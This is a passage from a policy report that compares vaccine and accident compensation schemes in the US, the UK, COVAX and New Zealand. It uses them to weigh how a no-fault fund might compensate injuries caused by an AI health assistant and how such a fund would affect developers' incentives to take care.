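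The delay is due to a shortage of special masters, not money. The 1986 Act allows only eight, and Congress would have to change the law to add more. Annual filings rose by 62% between 2015 and 2025, to about 1,300, and more than 3,400 petitions were waiting at the end of that period. The trust fund could cover about 15 years of spending at the 2025 fiscal year's rate of $314 million.

Legal costs have also grown. The fund paid lawyers about 10 cents for every dollar it paid claimants in 2015, and 45 cents by 2025. Average awards fell over the same period from about $400,000 to $138,000, partly because shoulder injuries are usually milder. A small claim can still need almost as much legal work as a large one.

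This affects the calculation for the chest-pain assistant, which assumed $2 million in settlement costs for $15 million in awards. With awards of $500,000 each, the 2015 ratio is probably the better guide, and it gives about $1.5 million for claimants' lawyers alone. At the 2025 ratio, their fees would be $6.7 million, and refusing to pay would cost more than paying only if over 21,000 users, rather than 6,400, reacted by going to hospital against the assistant's advice.

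### Did the lawsuits stop?

The wave of lawsuits over the pertussis vaccine (DTP) ended, and many of the claims moved to the fund. The fund received more than 4,200 petitions in the 1990 and 1991 fiscal years, a surge KFF attributes to parents' concerns about DTP. For some years it was unclear how far manufacturers would be protected if people went through the program and then sued.

*Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) settled most of that question. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a DTP shot in 1992, when she was six months old, and was left with a seizure disorder and developmental delays. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995, a month after the health department removed her seizure disorder from the Table. Without the Table's presumption that the vaccine caused the injury, they lost. They rejected the judgment and sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, arguing that the company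 could have sold a safer vaccine.

The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to two. The 1986 Act bars claims over side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the manufacturer made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The majority read this as blocking all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. The two dissenting justices would have made the manufacturer show that a better design could not have avoided the side effects. People can still sue over manufacturing faults and inadequate warnings, but they must go through the program first.

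If Congress protected AI developers on the same terms, the 30 people with rule harms would lose little, because their lawsuits would probably fail anyway. But some people with defect harms would lose a strong claim. The woman whose risk estimate was too low because the developer had never tested the assistant on women's symptoms would be suing over its design, and *Bruesewitz* bars such claims.

The program faced a larger test in the early 2000s, when more than 5,000 families filed petitions claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The special masters heard a few test cases instead of trying each petition separately. They considered 939 medical articles, 50 expert reports and testimony from 28 scientific experts, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Congress created a mechanism to address rare vaccine injuries* (2026). By 2010 they had rejected the claims. The program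 then dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in two years, most of them about autism.

Ordinary litigation could have sent thousands of similar claims to juries around the country, with inconsistent results. The program examined the evidence once, in detail, and reached the same conclusion as other scientific research. But it took eight years and did not convince everyone. Pearlman's list of pending appeals shows that one test-case family was still trying to reopen its case in late 2025.

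Some people still sue manufacturers, particularly over the HPV vaccine, which protects against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. About 200 people sued Merck, alleging that it had failed to warn them of the risks. A federal trial judge ruled for Merck in March 2025, finding that federal law overrode their claims, and they appealed. Within the program, only a quarter of the HPV petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 and since decided led to payment, although the unpaid ones include petitions that people withdrew, some of them in order to sue.

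Families who go to court instead can end up with nothing. The Charlotte Post's *Vaccine court lawyer now advises RFK on overhaul* (2026) describes a mother, Bostic, whose teenage son has lasting pain. She feels that her lawyer, Downing, steered them away from the program and towards a lawsuit against the manufacturer. The program dismissed her petition and paid Downing $445 an hour for his work on it. Three years later, she had received nothing.

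The program also resembles a lawsuit in many ways. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, reviewed nearly three decades of its records in a 2015 article, *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*. She concluded that a process Congress had designed to be quick and simple had become slow and adversarial. More claimants win now than when she wrote, but the delays remain, and Pearlman's figures show that the government had not conceded 59% of compensated cases. Engstrom's criticism matters for AI because the program is a no-fault fund, and removing the question of who was careless did not remove disputes over cause and the amount of compensation.

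### Immunity with very little compensation

COVID-19 vaccines belong to a different fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for vaccines and drugs that people receive in a public health emergency. Manufacturers have broad immunity from lawsuits, so this is usually the only way to seek compensation. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these totals for 1 June 2026:

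| | |
|---|---|
| Claims filed | 14,760 |
| Decisions | 8,004 |
| Found eligible for compensation | 149 |
| Paid | 90 |

Fewer than 2% of the decisions went in the claimant's favour. The program made 73% of its refusals because medical records were missing (3,081 claims) or the claim was filed late (2,673). Only 1,831 claims got as far as a decision on the injury and its cause, and about 8% of those succeeded. Many of the claims may still have been weak, because anyone who falls ill after a vaccination can suspect the vaccine.

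The program's rules make claims likely to fail. People must generally claim within a year of receiving the vaccine or drug, and some may not connect it with an illness until later. The program does not pay for lawyers, who could help them collect the records. For an injury without its own table, claimants need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the vaccine or drug directly caused it, a much higher standard than "more likely than not." HRSA staff decide claims without hearings, and refused claimants cannot appeal to a court. The program pays death benefits and covers medical costs and lost income that nobody else has paid, but it pays nothing for pain and suffering. According to KFF, about three quarters of its payments have been under $10,000.

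Moving COVID-19 vaccines into the older program would help, but the health secretary cannot do it alone. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit by a man with a blood-clotting disorder who wanted the secretary to add them. The judge noted that even if the secretary had done so, the man could not have received compensation unless Congress taxed the vaccine, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Beats Suit to Cover Covid Shot Injuries in Vaccine Program* (2025).

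The countermeasures program suggests that a law can stop lawsuits without compensating many people. Manufacturers keep their immunity however few claimants the fund pays. An AI developer could support a similar fund because it expects to gain immunity while few people are paid. A legislature could reduce this risk by making immunity depend on the fund's performance, for example on whether it decides claims within a fixed time.

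### Britain and the COVAX scheme

By contrast, Britain's Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme, created in 1979, pays a fixed sum (£120,000 as of 2025) to people whom a vaccine has left at least 60% disabled, and leaves them free to sue. The fixed sum avoids arguments over each person's losses, but someone who is 59% disabled receives nothing, and £120,000 is far too little for a young person who needs lifelong care. Despite the scheme, dozens of people with blood clots and related injuries sued AstraZeneca over its COVID-19 vaccine.

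COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had the first vaccine injury fund to operate across many countries, covering 92 low- and middle-income economies. It offered a lump sum for death or permanent impairment, linked to average income in the claimant's country. This formula made the cost manageable but meant lower payments for the same injury in poorer countries. Anyone who accepted the money gave up the right to sue.

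| | Who funds it | What an injured person can receive | Can they sue the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine program | Manufacturers, through a tax on doses | Medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering | Only after using the program, and not over the vaccine's design |
| US countermeasures program | Taxpayers | Unpaid medical costs and lost income | Almost never |
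| UK scheme | Taxpayers | £120,000 (2025) | Yes |
| COVAX scheme | Donors, through a levy on doses | A lump sum linked to national income | Not after accepting payment |

Manufacturers are best protected where the law blocks claims directly, as it does in both American programs. The schemes differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a small fund that still lets people sue seems unlikely to keep the seriously injured out of court.

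### Who decides which injuries count?

It is far easier to claim compensation for an injury on the Table, so it matters who controls the Table. The health secretary can add or remove injuries by regulation. For the main program, the secretary must first consult the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, a nine-member panel of health professionals, lawyers and members of the public, and then allow 180 days for public comment. People can also challenge the regulation in court.

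Shoulder injuries show how the Table can shift even when the medical facts are fairly clear. They usually result from putting the needle in the wrong place, so many are closer to defect harms than to rule harms. In January 2021, around the change of administration, the department published a rule removing them from the Table, arguing that they came from poor technique and not the vaccine itself. It later rescinded the rule, although neither the vaccines nor the injuries had changed.

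The disputes of 2026 go much further. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and Ted Kennedy's nephew, has criticised vaccines for many years. He has called the program a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption", though KFF found that he gave no evidence for this. He wants the program to cover more injuries, including autism, and advocates linked to him have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions.

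Kennedy has also changed who advises on the program. By January he had removed at least four of the advisory commission's nine members before their terms ended, according to STAT's *RFK Jr. is moving to remake a little-known vaccine panel* (2026). The Charlotte Post reports that his department gave Downing's law firm a no-bid contract, now worth $410,000, to advise on an overhaul. A separate group of lawyers who represent claimants has threatened to sue unless Kennedy adds certain injuries to the program's list. These lawyers know the program's failings well, but a longer list would also bring them more paid work.

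Adding autism to the Table could bankrupt the trust fund. Millions of Americans have autism, and the fund could pay only about 34,000 claims at the average 2025 award of $138,000. Awards for lifelong care would be far larger than that average. The Table would also presume that vaccines had caused autism, although the program's own special masters found, after eight years of evidence, that vaccines did not cause it.

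Kennedy has more freedom over the countermeasures program because the law does not require him to consult an advisory committee or the public. In July his department announced plans for a table of COVID-19 injuries, which it intended to propose in November and open to comments until January 2027, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. A sound table would help people with well-established injuries, such as the rare heart inflammation that has mainly affected young men. Health lawyer Richard Hughes sees that benefit but warns that Kennedy might adopt an unscientific table and then argue that no court can review it, as Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports.

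In October the department announced a vaccine injury clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better data could help researchers identify real injuries. But paying doctors for reports will probably produce more reports whether or not vaccines are responsible, and campaigners may use the increase to argue for a longer list.

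A secretary could also try to shrink the program. In January the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending six vaccines, including the flu vaccine, for all children. A federal court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) says that if the schedule took effect, the secretary might try to remove the flu vaccine from the Table, though it is unclear whether the law lets him. If he removed it, people injured by the vaccine could sue the manufacturer but could no longer claim from the fund. The manufacturer would lose its protection and still owe the tax until Congress repealed it.

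A fund for AI injuries would need a list or some other test of which injuries count, and whoever controlled that test could quietly change what the public had agreed to pay for. Writing the list into a statute would make such changes harder, but it would also make the list slow to correct. Congress has left the vaccine program's $250,000 limits unchanged for almost forty years.

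## How does New Zealand's accident scheme work without injury lawsuits?

While the American vaccine programs cover a limited set of products, New Zealand's scheme covers almost every accidental injury in the country. It has replaced most lawsuits for compensation since 1974. Someone injured there by an AI system could claim without waiting for a new fund, as long as the injury fits the scheme's definitions.

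### The 1967 report and its bargain

New Zealand began compensating injured workers without proof of fault in 1900. The weekly payments were small and stopped after six years, though a worker could also sue a careless employer. By the 1960s many workers could not live on the payments, according to ACC's *Our history*, and the government set up a Royal Commission under the judge Owen Woodhouse.

The commission reported in 1967. It criticised injury lawsuits as expensive to run and called the remedies available to injured people "a form of lottery", as Andrew (2024), in *ACC and treatment injuries*, recounts. It recommended a single no-fault scheme and an end to the right to sue for injury. The scheme would rest on five principles, which MBIE's *Accident compensation regulatory system*, a page from the ministry that advises on the scheme, explains roughly as follows:

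- Community responsibility: the community supports people whose injuries stop them from contributing through work.
- Comprehensive entitlement: people with similar incapacity get similar help, whatever caused the injury.
- Complete rehabilitation: the scheme helps people recover physically and return to work.
- Real compensation: payments reflect the income a person has lost, and recognise permanent impairment.
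- Administrative efficiency: the scheme handles claims promptly, consistently and cheaply.

Parliament passed the first Accident Compensation Act in 1972 without opposition. It covered employees and people hurt by motor vehicles. In 1973 a new Labour government added students, visitors and people without paid work, and the scheme opened in April 1974. In return for cover, everyone gave up the right to sue for compensation, including people who might have won far more in court.

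The second principle has been applied only to injury. A man who loses the use of his legs in a fall gets much more help than he would if disease had caused the same disability. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, recommended in 1988 that the scheme cover sickness too, but Parliament has never extended it that far.

### What an injured person receives

Suppose a builder who earns NZ$1,500 a week falls off a ladder at home and breaks his hip. His doctor sends a claim to the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that runs the scheme. Nobody asks whether he was careless or whether the ladder was badly made.

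ACC helps pay for his treatment. After the first week it also pays him 80% of his usual earnings, or NZ$1,200 a week, for as long as the injury keeps him from working. It can pay for retraining or changes to his house, and he may get a lump sum if he is permanently impaired. He gets nothing for pain and suffering as such. His weekly payments can end once he can work 30 hours a week in a job that suits his experience, education or training, even if he can never go back to building.

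The money comes from five accounts, which ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes as independent of each other, so that none can subsidise another.

| Account | Injuries it covers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Injuries at work | Employers and the self-employed |
| Earners' | Injuries to workers outside work | Workers, through a levy on earnings |
| Motor Vehicle | Injuries involving vehicles on the road | Vehicle owners and drivers |
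| Non-Earners' | Injuries to people without paid work | The government |
| Treatment Injury | Injuries caused by health treatment | Workers and the government, through the two accounts above |

According to Bolivar in *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk*, the levy on workers rose to 1.75% of earnings in April 2026 and applies to the first NZ$156,641. A worker pays at most about NZ$2,741 a year. Doctors and hospitals pay no levy for the patients they injure, so the public already bears the cost of treatment injuries.

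The builder cannot sue the ladder's maker for compensation, because the law bars such claims for any injury the scheme covers. He could sue for exemplary damages, which punish a defendant's conduct, but these are hard to win. In *Couch v Attorney-General* (2010), New Zealand's Supreme Court limited them in negligence cases to defendants who knew of the risk and consciously took it. A developer that applies a 0.2% chest-pain threshold knows the threshold will leave some users injured, but a court is unlikely to punish a company for obeying a rule that a public body imposed.

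### Where an accident ends

The bargain removed arguments about fault, but it made the definition of a covered injury far more important. The *Accident Compensation Act 2001* contains the current definitions. An accident usually involves a force outside the body, such as gravity in a fall. It can also mean being burned, swallowing or inhaling something on a particular occasion, or absorbing a chemical through the skin within a month. Inhaling a virus counts only if someone committed a crime by exposing the victim to it.

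The Act generally excludes illness and injuries that develop gradually. The main exceptions are diseases caused by work and harm resulting from treatment or another covered injury. A worker who gets a lung disease from factory dust can therefore be covered, while someone who gets the same disease from dust at home usually can't.

These boundaries can change. Since October 2022, the Act has treated the internal forces of labour as an accident if they cause any of a list of injuries to the person giving birth. New Zealand Parliament's *Accident Compensation (Extended Cover for FENZ Personnel) Amendment Bill* (2026), published in July 2026, would give volunteer firefighters the same treatment as paid ones for injuries on duty. In both cases, the injuries on either side of the boundary are the same and only their legal category differs.

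Mental injury gets narrower cover than physical injury. The Act defines it as a clinically significant behavioural, cognitive or psychological dysfunction, and covers it only when it results from a physical injury, certain crimes (mainly sexual offences), or a single sudden event at work that could be expected to harm people generally. A train driver who sees his train hit someone could qualify under the last of these, but a colleague who hears the collision over the telephone could not, because the Act requires a worker to be close by and to experience the event directly.

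### Treatment injuries and the disputes that remain

Most claims cause no argument. According to the Actuaries Institute, ACC accepted 99% of about two million claims in the 2024/25 financial year, and 81% were for medical treatment only. A sprained ankle, for example, is cheap to treat and its cause is usually obvious.

Patients injured by their treatment have a much harder time, because most of them were already ill. ACC declines about 37% of their claims, compared with 2% of other claims, as Andrew reports from ACC's own website. Before 2005 a patient had to show either a medical error, which brought fault back into a no-fault scheme, or a rare and severe complication. Parliament then replaced these tests with the broader idea of a treatment injury, but patients still have to show that:

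- they were seeking or receiving treatment from a registered health professional, or receiving it at one's direction
- the treatment more likely than not caused the injury
- the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment

Even then, ACC can refuse if the patient's underlying condition wholly or substantially caused the injury, if the injury resulted solely from a decision about how to allocate resources, or if the patient unreasonably delayed or refused consent to treatment.

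The deciding issue in *YZ v Accident Compensation Corp* was the patient's underlying health. He believed that vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, had caused his erectile dysfunction. ACC argued that his age and medical history were important causes in their own right. He cited journal articles suggesting a probable link with the drug, but the District Court did not accept them as proof that it had caused his condition, and he lost.

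Under the *Althen* test in the American vaccine program, the articles might have supplied his medical theory, but not the account of what happened in his own case. Patients in New Zealand don't have to sue a defendant, but Andrew concludes from *YZ* that they still need their own medical expert to argue with ACC, whom many cannot afford.

Someone whose claim ACC declines has three months to ask for an independent review, and can then appeal to the District Court. ACC declined 49,154 treatment injury claims lodged in the ten years to June 2021, and only 2,715 of these, or about 6%, went to review. The District Court decided 209 cases and upheld ACC's decision in 152.

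Andrew, who was a medical student when he wrote the article, doubts that the low number of challenges means most refusals were correct. He points out that legal aid is scarce and that a 2015 official review found that many claimants struggled to understand the process. He also thinks that ACC has a conflict of interest, since it decides claims it would have to pay, and that the vaguely worded exclusions leave it room to refuse. The 37% refusal rate doesn't prove that this conflict affects decisions, because it is hard to tell a treatment injury from the illness that led to the treatment. But ACC's decision was not upheld in more than a quarter of the District Court cases, so it clearly gets some wrong.

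Waiting for a decision can also cost people money. Some live on welfare while they wait, and the welfare ministry recovered part of it once ACC paid. The High Court ruled this practice illegal, but Parliament legalised it in March 2026 (RNZ, 2026). The people affected include survivors of sexual abuse and women with birth injuries.

Andrew would have an independent panel of health professionals, instead of ACC, decide treatment injury claims. The panel would refuse cover only if the injury was due solely to the patient's existing condition or was a "predictable risk" of the treatment. The change would help many patients, but an AI fund should not copy the predictable-risk exclusion. Like Erdélyi and Erdélyi's condition that an injury be unforeseeable, it could exclude the people the fund was created to pay. Claimants would have to argue that an injury can be predictable across a million users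 and still be unlikely for each of them.

### Can the country afford it?

ACC recorded a NZ$7.2 billion deficit in 2023/24, after a NZ$911 million surplus the year before, according to RNZ's *ACC announces $7.2 billion deficit* (2024). The main reason was a NZ$8.7 billion increase in the expected future cost of existing claims. ACC blamed rising costs, slower rehabilitation and court decisions that had widened the scheme.

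The deficit fell to NZ$1.5 billion in 2024/25. In June 2025, ACC expected to pay NZ$63.6 billion for injuries that had already happened and had NZ$51.1 billion invested to pay for them, according to Investment News. It does not need all the money at once, because payments for a serious injury can continue for decades. Warren Forster, a legal expert, told the NZ Herald after the 2024 deficit that ACC's estimates constantly go up and down and that people should take "a pretty mature view". He is right that one year's deficit means little, but the trend in actual payments is more concerning. ACC says they more than doubled in ten years and would double again in six at the current rate, which its board calls "clearly unsustainable".

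Much of the pressure comes from people staying on weekly payments longer. A decade ago, about 5% were still receiving them a year after their injury, compared with about 9% now, according to Bolivar. Some also comes from what ACC calls sensitive claims, which mostly concern mental injury from sexual violence. In December 2023 the Court of Appeal made more of these claimants eligible for payments, and in 2024/25 sensitive claims added NZ$541 million to the expected cost of claims, largely because of backdated payments.

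In January 2026, ACC published a turnaround plan to avoid a NZ$26 billion deficit by hiring more case managers and getting people with less serious injuries off long-term payments (RNZ's *ACC's plan to avoid $26 billion deficit*, 2026). The early results are good. ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* (2026) puts the deficit for the first nine months of 2025/26 at only NZ$62 million. The number of people on weekly payments for more than a year grew by 13% in 2023/24 but fell by 0.7% in the year to July 2026.

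That fall may reflect stricter decisions as well as faster recoveries. Newstalk ZB's *ACC announces chief executive Megan Main won't seek reappointment* notes that ACC has taken a tougher approach to moving people off support. The government has prepared a bill on the scheme's boundaries that could limit the cost of court decisions like the one in 2023. Bolivar reports that ministers were still consulting on it in August 2026.

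An AI fund could face similar swings. Its designers might base a levy on the 30 rule harms that a public panel expected, and a court might then decide that the fund's wording also covers the 20 residual harms. That would raise the bill by two thirds without any change in the AI system or its threshold. A reserve and clear wording about which injuries the fund covers would help.

### Did New Zealanders prefer compensation to lawsuits?

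Geoffrey Palmer, a lawyer who helped design the scheme and became prime minister in 1989, argues that New Zealanders gave up injury lawsuits because they valued compensation more. The legal scholar Jesse Wall disputes this. Their disagreement matters for AI because a government that wants to replace lawsuits with a fund needs to know what people would be willing to give up.

The history gives Palmer some support. Workers before 1974 complained mainly that their payments were too small, although they already had the right to sue careless employers. The commission proposed better payments and the abolition of that right in the same report, and Parliament agreed without a contested vote. Governments of both main parties have since changed the levies, the benefits and the insurers without bringing back ordinary injury lawsuits. Private companies, for example, insured work accidents for a year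 from July 1999.

But an undisputed vote in Parliament is weak evidence of what the public wanted. New Zealanders never voted separately on giving up lawsuits, and the same package gave them better payments, so nobody can tell how many would have kept the right to sue if they could have had both. They may also have wanted careless people held to account but expected prosecutions, professional discipline or exemplary damages to do that. And because people now get the scheme automatically, they may still accept it as much out of habit as preference.

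In 1974, people in New Zealand gave up the right to bring injury lawsuits they might lose, and in return they got cover for nearly every accident, at work, at home or on the road. Users of an AI product with its own fund would give up the same right for protection against only a few injuries. Even if Palmer is right about New Zealand, people might reasonably refuse that exchange.

### Which AI injuries would the scheme cover now?

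No New Zealand court appears to have decided how the scheme applies to an injury caused by AI. The answers in the table are inferences from the wording of the Act.

| Injury | Would ACC cover it? | Could the person sue for compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car hits a cyclist | Yes | No |
| A consumer health app tells a man with a heart attack to stay at home | Probably not | Yes, but he would probably lose if the app followed a sound rule |
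| A nurse gives him the same advice, using the same AI | Uncertain | Only if ACC does not cover him |
| A chatbot worsens a user's mental illness, without physical injury | Probably not | Yes |
| An AI agent wastes someone's money, defames her or exposes her private data | No | Yes |

The cyclist has the easiest claim. A moving vehicle injured her, so she is covered whether the car malfunctioned, followed a public rule or had a human driver. Britain's insurer-first law would require her to show that the car was driving itself, but ACC would not. ACC would pay her from the Motor Vehicle Account, and the manufacturer would not have to compensate her even if its software was faulty.

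Unlike the cyclist, the man with the 0.15% estimate was not hurt by an outside force. He had a heart attack, which the Act excludes unless it is a treatment injury or results from unusual physical strain at work. If he was using an app at home, he was not seeking treatment from a registered health professional, so his heart attack is probably not a treatment injury. The bar on lawsuits would then not apply to him, but he would have to prove that a careful developer had done something wrong.

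His chances improve if he rang a public health line and a nurse used the assistant to advise him. Under the treatment injury rules, treatment includes diagnosis, a decision not to treat and a failure to treat in time. It also includes the policies and processes that a health organisation uses to directly support treatment. A threshold for sending people to hospital looks like such a policy, so the man could argue that applying it was part of his treatment, even though the software worked perfectly.

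ACC would have two good replies. The first is that his underlying heart disease caused the damage. He would answer that he is claiming only for the lasting injury that prompt care would have prevented. That is a question for cardiologists, and he might win it.

ACC could also argue that the injury was due solely to a decision about resources, because the panel chose the 0.2% threshold to save 80,000 hospital visits. This would be harder for him to answer, since the better the panel documented its choice, the more easily ACC could show that saving resources was the reason for it. His best answer is that resources were not the sole cause, because the nurse also made a clinical decision to apply the threshold to him. He could add that the panel also wanted to spare patients the risks of unnecessary procedures. It is uncertain which side would win.

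The woman whose risk was underestimated because nobody had tested the assistant on women's symptoms would have a simpler case if a nurse had used the assistant. The Act counts a tool's failure as part of treatment, and her injury did not result from a decision to save hospital visits. New Zealand's scheme may therefore be more likely to pay for a defect harm than for a rule harm. In exchange for cover, she would lose the right to sue the careless developer for compensation.

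The scheme would treat the 20 people with residual harms the same as the 30 with rule harms. ACC would decide whether each person qualified as having a treatment injury, not whether the panel had rejected a threshold that would have sent them to hospital. Nobody would have to separate the two groups, but ACC could not charge the public body for the injuries its choice caused.

The scheme would not cover most mental harm from AI. A user who became delusional over months of conversations with a chatbot would have no physical injury and no sudden event at work. Workers who develop psychological problems from reviewing violent images for an AI company probably wouldn't be covered either, since they saw the events on a screen and the harm built up gradually. These people could still sue, as could those who lost money, reputation or privacy, because the scheme bars lawsuits only for injuries it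 covers.

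## Do producers become less careful when a fund pays?

New Zealand's accident scheme would pay a cyclist hit by a self-driving car even if faulty software caused the crash, and the manufacturer would owe her no compensation. American vaccine companies pay the same tax on each dose of a vaccine, however many people it injures. Economists expect producers to take less care under terms like these. The evidence is mixed, partly because lawsuits are only one of several things that keep products safe.

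### A model of care

In the standard economic model, a firm chooses a level of care, x, to make its total cost as small as possible:

c(x) + s · p(x) · L

Here c(x) is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of care, L is the loss if harm happens, and s is the share of the loss that the firm bears. A firm that bears the whole loss (s = 1) keeps adding care until another dollar spent on it would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. This level of care is also best for society. If s is below 1, the firm stops sooner.

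Suppose five developers of equal size sell health assistants. One of them could run a $2 million test that would find a fault and prevent ten injuries costing $400,000 each, or $4 million in total. The test is worth running, but the developer's decision depends on who would otherwise pay for the injuries.

| Who pays for the injuries | Developer's share (s) | What the developer saves by testing | Does it run the test? |
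|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 100% | $4 million | Yes |
| A fund with a levy on each developer's own losses, topped up by taxpayers | 60% | $2.4 million | Yes |
| A fund with a flat levy on all five developers | 20% | $0.8 million | No |
| Taxpayers | 0% | Nothing | No |

Under the flat levy, the test cuts the fund's bill by $4 million, but $3.2 million of the saving goes to the developer's four competitors.

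The test costs $2 million and saves $4 million, so the developer runs it if its share of the loss is more than half. A fund can therefore keep the developer careful in this case without charging it for the whole loss. If the test cost $3 million, the 60% levy would no longer be enough, although society would still gain $1 million from testing. Even under a flat levy, the developer would take cheap precautions, such as running a $500,000 test to save itself $800,000.

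Lawsuits rarely make s equal to 1 either. If only three in ten injured people sued and won full damages, testing would save the developer $1.2 million, ignoring legal costs. That is less than testing would cost, so the developer would not test. Replacing those lawsuits with the 60% levy would make it more careful. For rule harms, the developer's share is already close to zero, because a developer that followed a publicly chosen threshold would probably win in court.

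*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) applies a similar model to an AI that diagnoses COVID-19. The developer can reduce errors by collecting more training data, but the insurer sees only the losses, not the effort. A fund for the chest-pain assistant would have the same problem. The public sets the threshold, but the developer could still put less effort into accuracy.

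A firm's share can also be too high. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) cites an estimate that vaccine companies in the early 1980s spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar of compensation. Many of the claims against them were for brain damage that the whooping cough vaccine DTP had probably not caused, so more careful manufacturing could not have prevented those claims.

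### Did companies stop improving vaccines?

Before Congress created the vaccine fund, the National Academies' *Vaccine Injury Compensation and Liability Remedies* set out ten options for reform. One was a fund that would bar injured people from suing manufacturers and leave its administrators to act against misconduct. The report warned that this would remove whatever incentive lawsuits gave manufacturers to improve their vaccines, and that the administrators might not pursue misconduct vigorously.

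Research on new vaccines increased. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, counted new clinical trials of vaccines between 1983 and 1999. She studied three federal policies that made some vaccines more profitable: the injury fund, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and a 1993 decision that Medicare would cover flu vaccination. She compared vaccine trials for the diseases these policies affected with those for up to 26 other diseases. The policies were associated with about 1.2 extra trials a year for each affected disease, compared with an earlier average of 0.5, which she describes as a 2.5-fold increase. More approvals followed after about seven years. She found no clear effect on patents or animal testing.

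Her estimate combines the effects of all three policies, and only the fund reduced liability. Her yearly counts of trials give a rough idea of what happened to the vaccines the fund covered. Companies began only two trials of whooping cough vaccines from 1983 to 1986, but 14 from 1988 to 1990. Trials of diphtheria and tetanus vaccines also increased, though some of these were probably the same combination vaccines counted again. Trials of polio vaccines and of measles, mumps and rubella vaccines hardly changed. Research grew most on the vaccine that had attracted the most lawsuits, which seems inconsistent with the fear that companies would stop trying.

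But Finkelstein measured investment, and more trials do not necessarily make vaccines safer. She thought most of the extra investment due to the fund was probably wasteful, because very good vaccines already existed for three of the four disease groups it covered.

The whooping cough vaccine was the one most in need of improvement. The newer acellular vaccine, which contains selected proteins instead of whole bacteria, causes far fewer reactions. The United States switched to it in 1997 (Lapidot and Gill, 2016, *The Pertussis resurgence*), so manufacturers' protection from lawsuits did not prevent the change.

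That protection doesn't explain much of the switch to acellular vaccines either. Japan halted whole-cell vaccination in 1975 after reports of bad reactions and adopted the first acellular vaccines in 1981, according to *Bordetella pertussis population dynamics and phylogeny in Japan*. About two dozen acellular vaccines emerged in various countries during the 1980s, according to *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*, and the US National Institutes of Health supported a large Swedish trial that began in 1986, two years before the fund opened. *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Introduction of the Acellular Pertussis Vaccine* explains that American companies also had a commercial reason to switch, because complaints about reactions had reduced vaccination in the late 1980s. The lawsuits may have added to the pressure, but nobody can say by how much.

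But protection from the acellular vaccine fades faster, and whooping cough has increased in almost every country that adopted it. Lapidot and Gill report that children were up to 15 times more likely to catch the disease five years after finishing the vaccine course than in the first year. The switch was therefore a value trade-off, with fewer reactions but more whooping cough. An injury fund covers reactions but pays nothing to a child who falls ill because her protection has worn off. A levy based only on compensated injuries could thus encourage companies to make a milder vaccine even if it protected fewer people.

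### Did vaccines become more dangerous?

Two studies compare the safety of vaccines from before and after the 1986 law, with conflicting results. Philipson and colleagues used the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a federal database of suspected side effects. From 1990 to 2006, the five vaccines introduced before the fund averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000, and the eight they counted as newer averaged 9.28. The difference was not statistically significant, so they found no evidence that the fund had made vaccines less safe.

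This is weak evidence, because the reports do not establish that a vaccine caused the problem. The researchers also had no count of the doses given, so they divided the reports by the number of children of the recommended age, which can be misleading. For whooping cough, the old DTP vaccine had 4.35 reports per 100,000 and the acellular version had 8.43, although trials had found the acellular version much milder. This is probably because the calculation for DTP included young children in every year up to 2006, long after the United States had stopped using it routinely.

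The study also counted the flu vaccine as new, although it dates from the 1940s. This mistake hardly matters, because leaving it out would raise the average for the newer vaccines only to 10.3.

DeLong (2017), in *Is “Delitigation” Associated with a Change in Product Safety?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Using national and state data, she found significantly more adverse events for vaccines licensed after the law than for older ones. She then estimated how much of this gap could be explained by measured differences between the two groups, and the results suggested that the law was responsible.

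The unexplained part of a gap can have other causes. Newer vaccines often protect against different diseases and may go to people of different ages. Doctors may report more problems with an unfamiliar vaccine. Neither study can show what the same vaccines would have been like if people had kept the right to sue.

The law's effect on prices is much clearer. Philipson and colleagues found that the price of DTP, excluding tax and adjusted for inflation, fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995. Over the same period, the price rose slightly for a similar vaccine that lacked the whooping cough component and had attracted few lawsuits. In 1986, before the fund, liability accounted for nearly 96% of DTP's price. *Can ‘delitigation’ transform an industry?* (DeLong, 2018) found that investors reacted more favourably to newly licensed vaccines after the law.

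Companies and investors therefore watched liability closely. If safety did not suffer when liability fell, something else was probably keeping vaccines safe. Philipson and colleagues think it was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires clinical trials before it approves a vaccine. If the FDA requires more safety than lawsuits would, removing the lawsuits lowers the price without changing the product. The researchers note that companies rarely run more trials than the agency requires.

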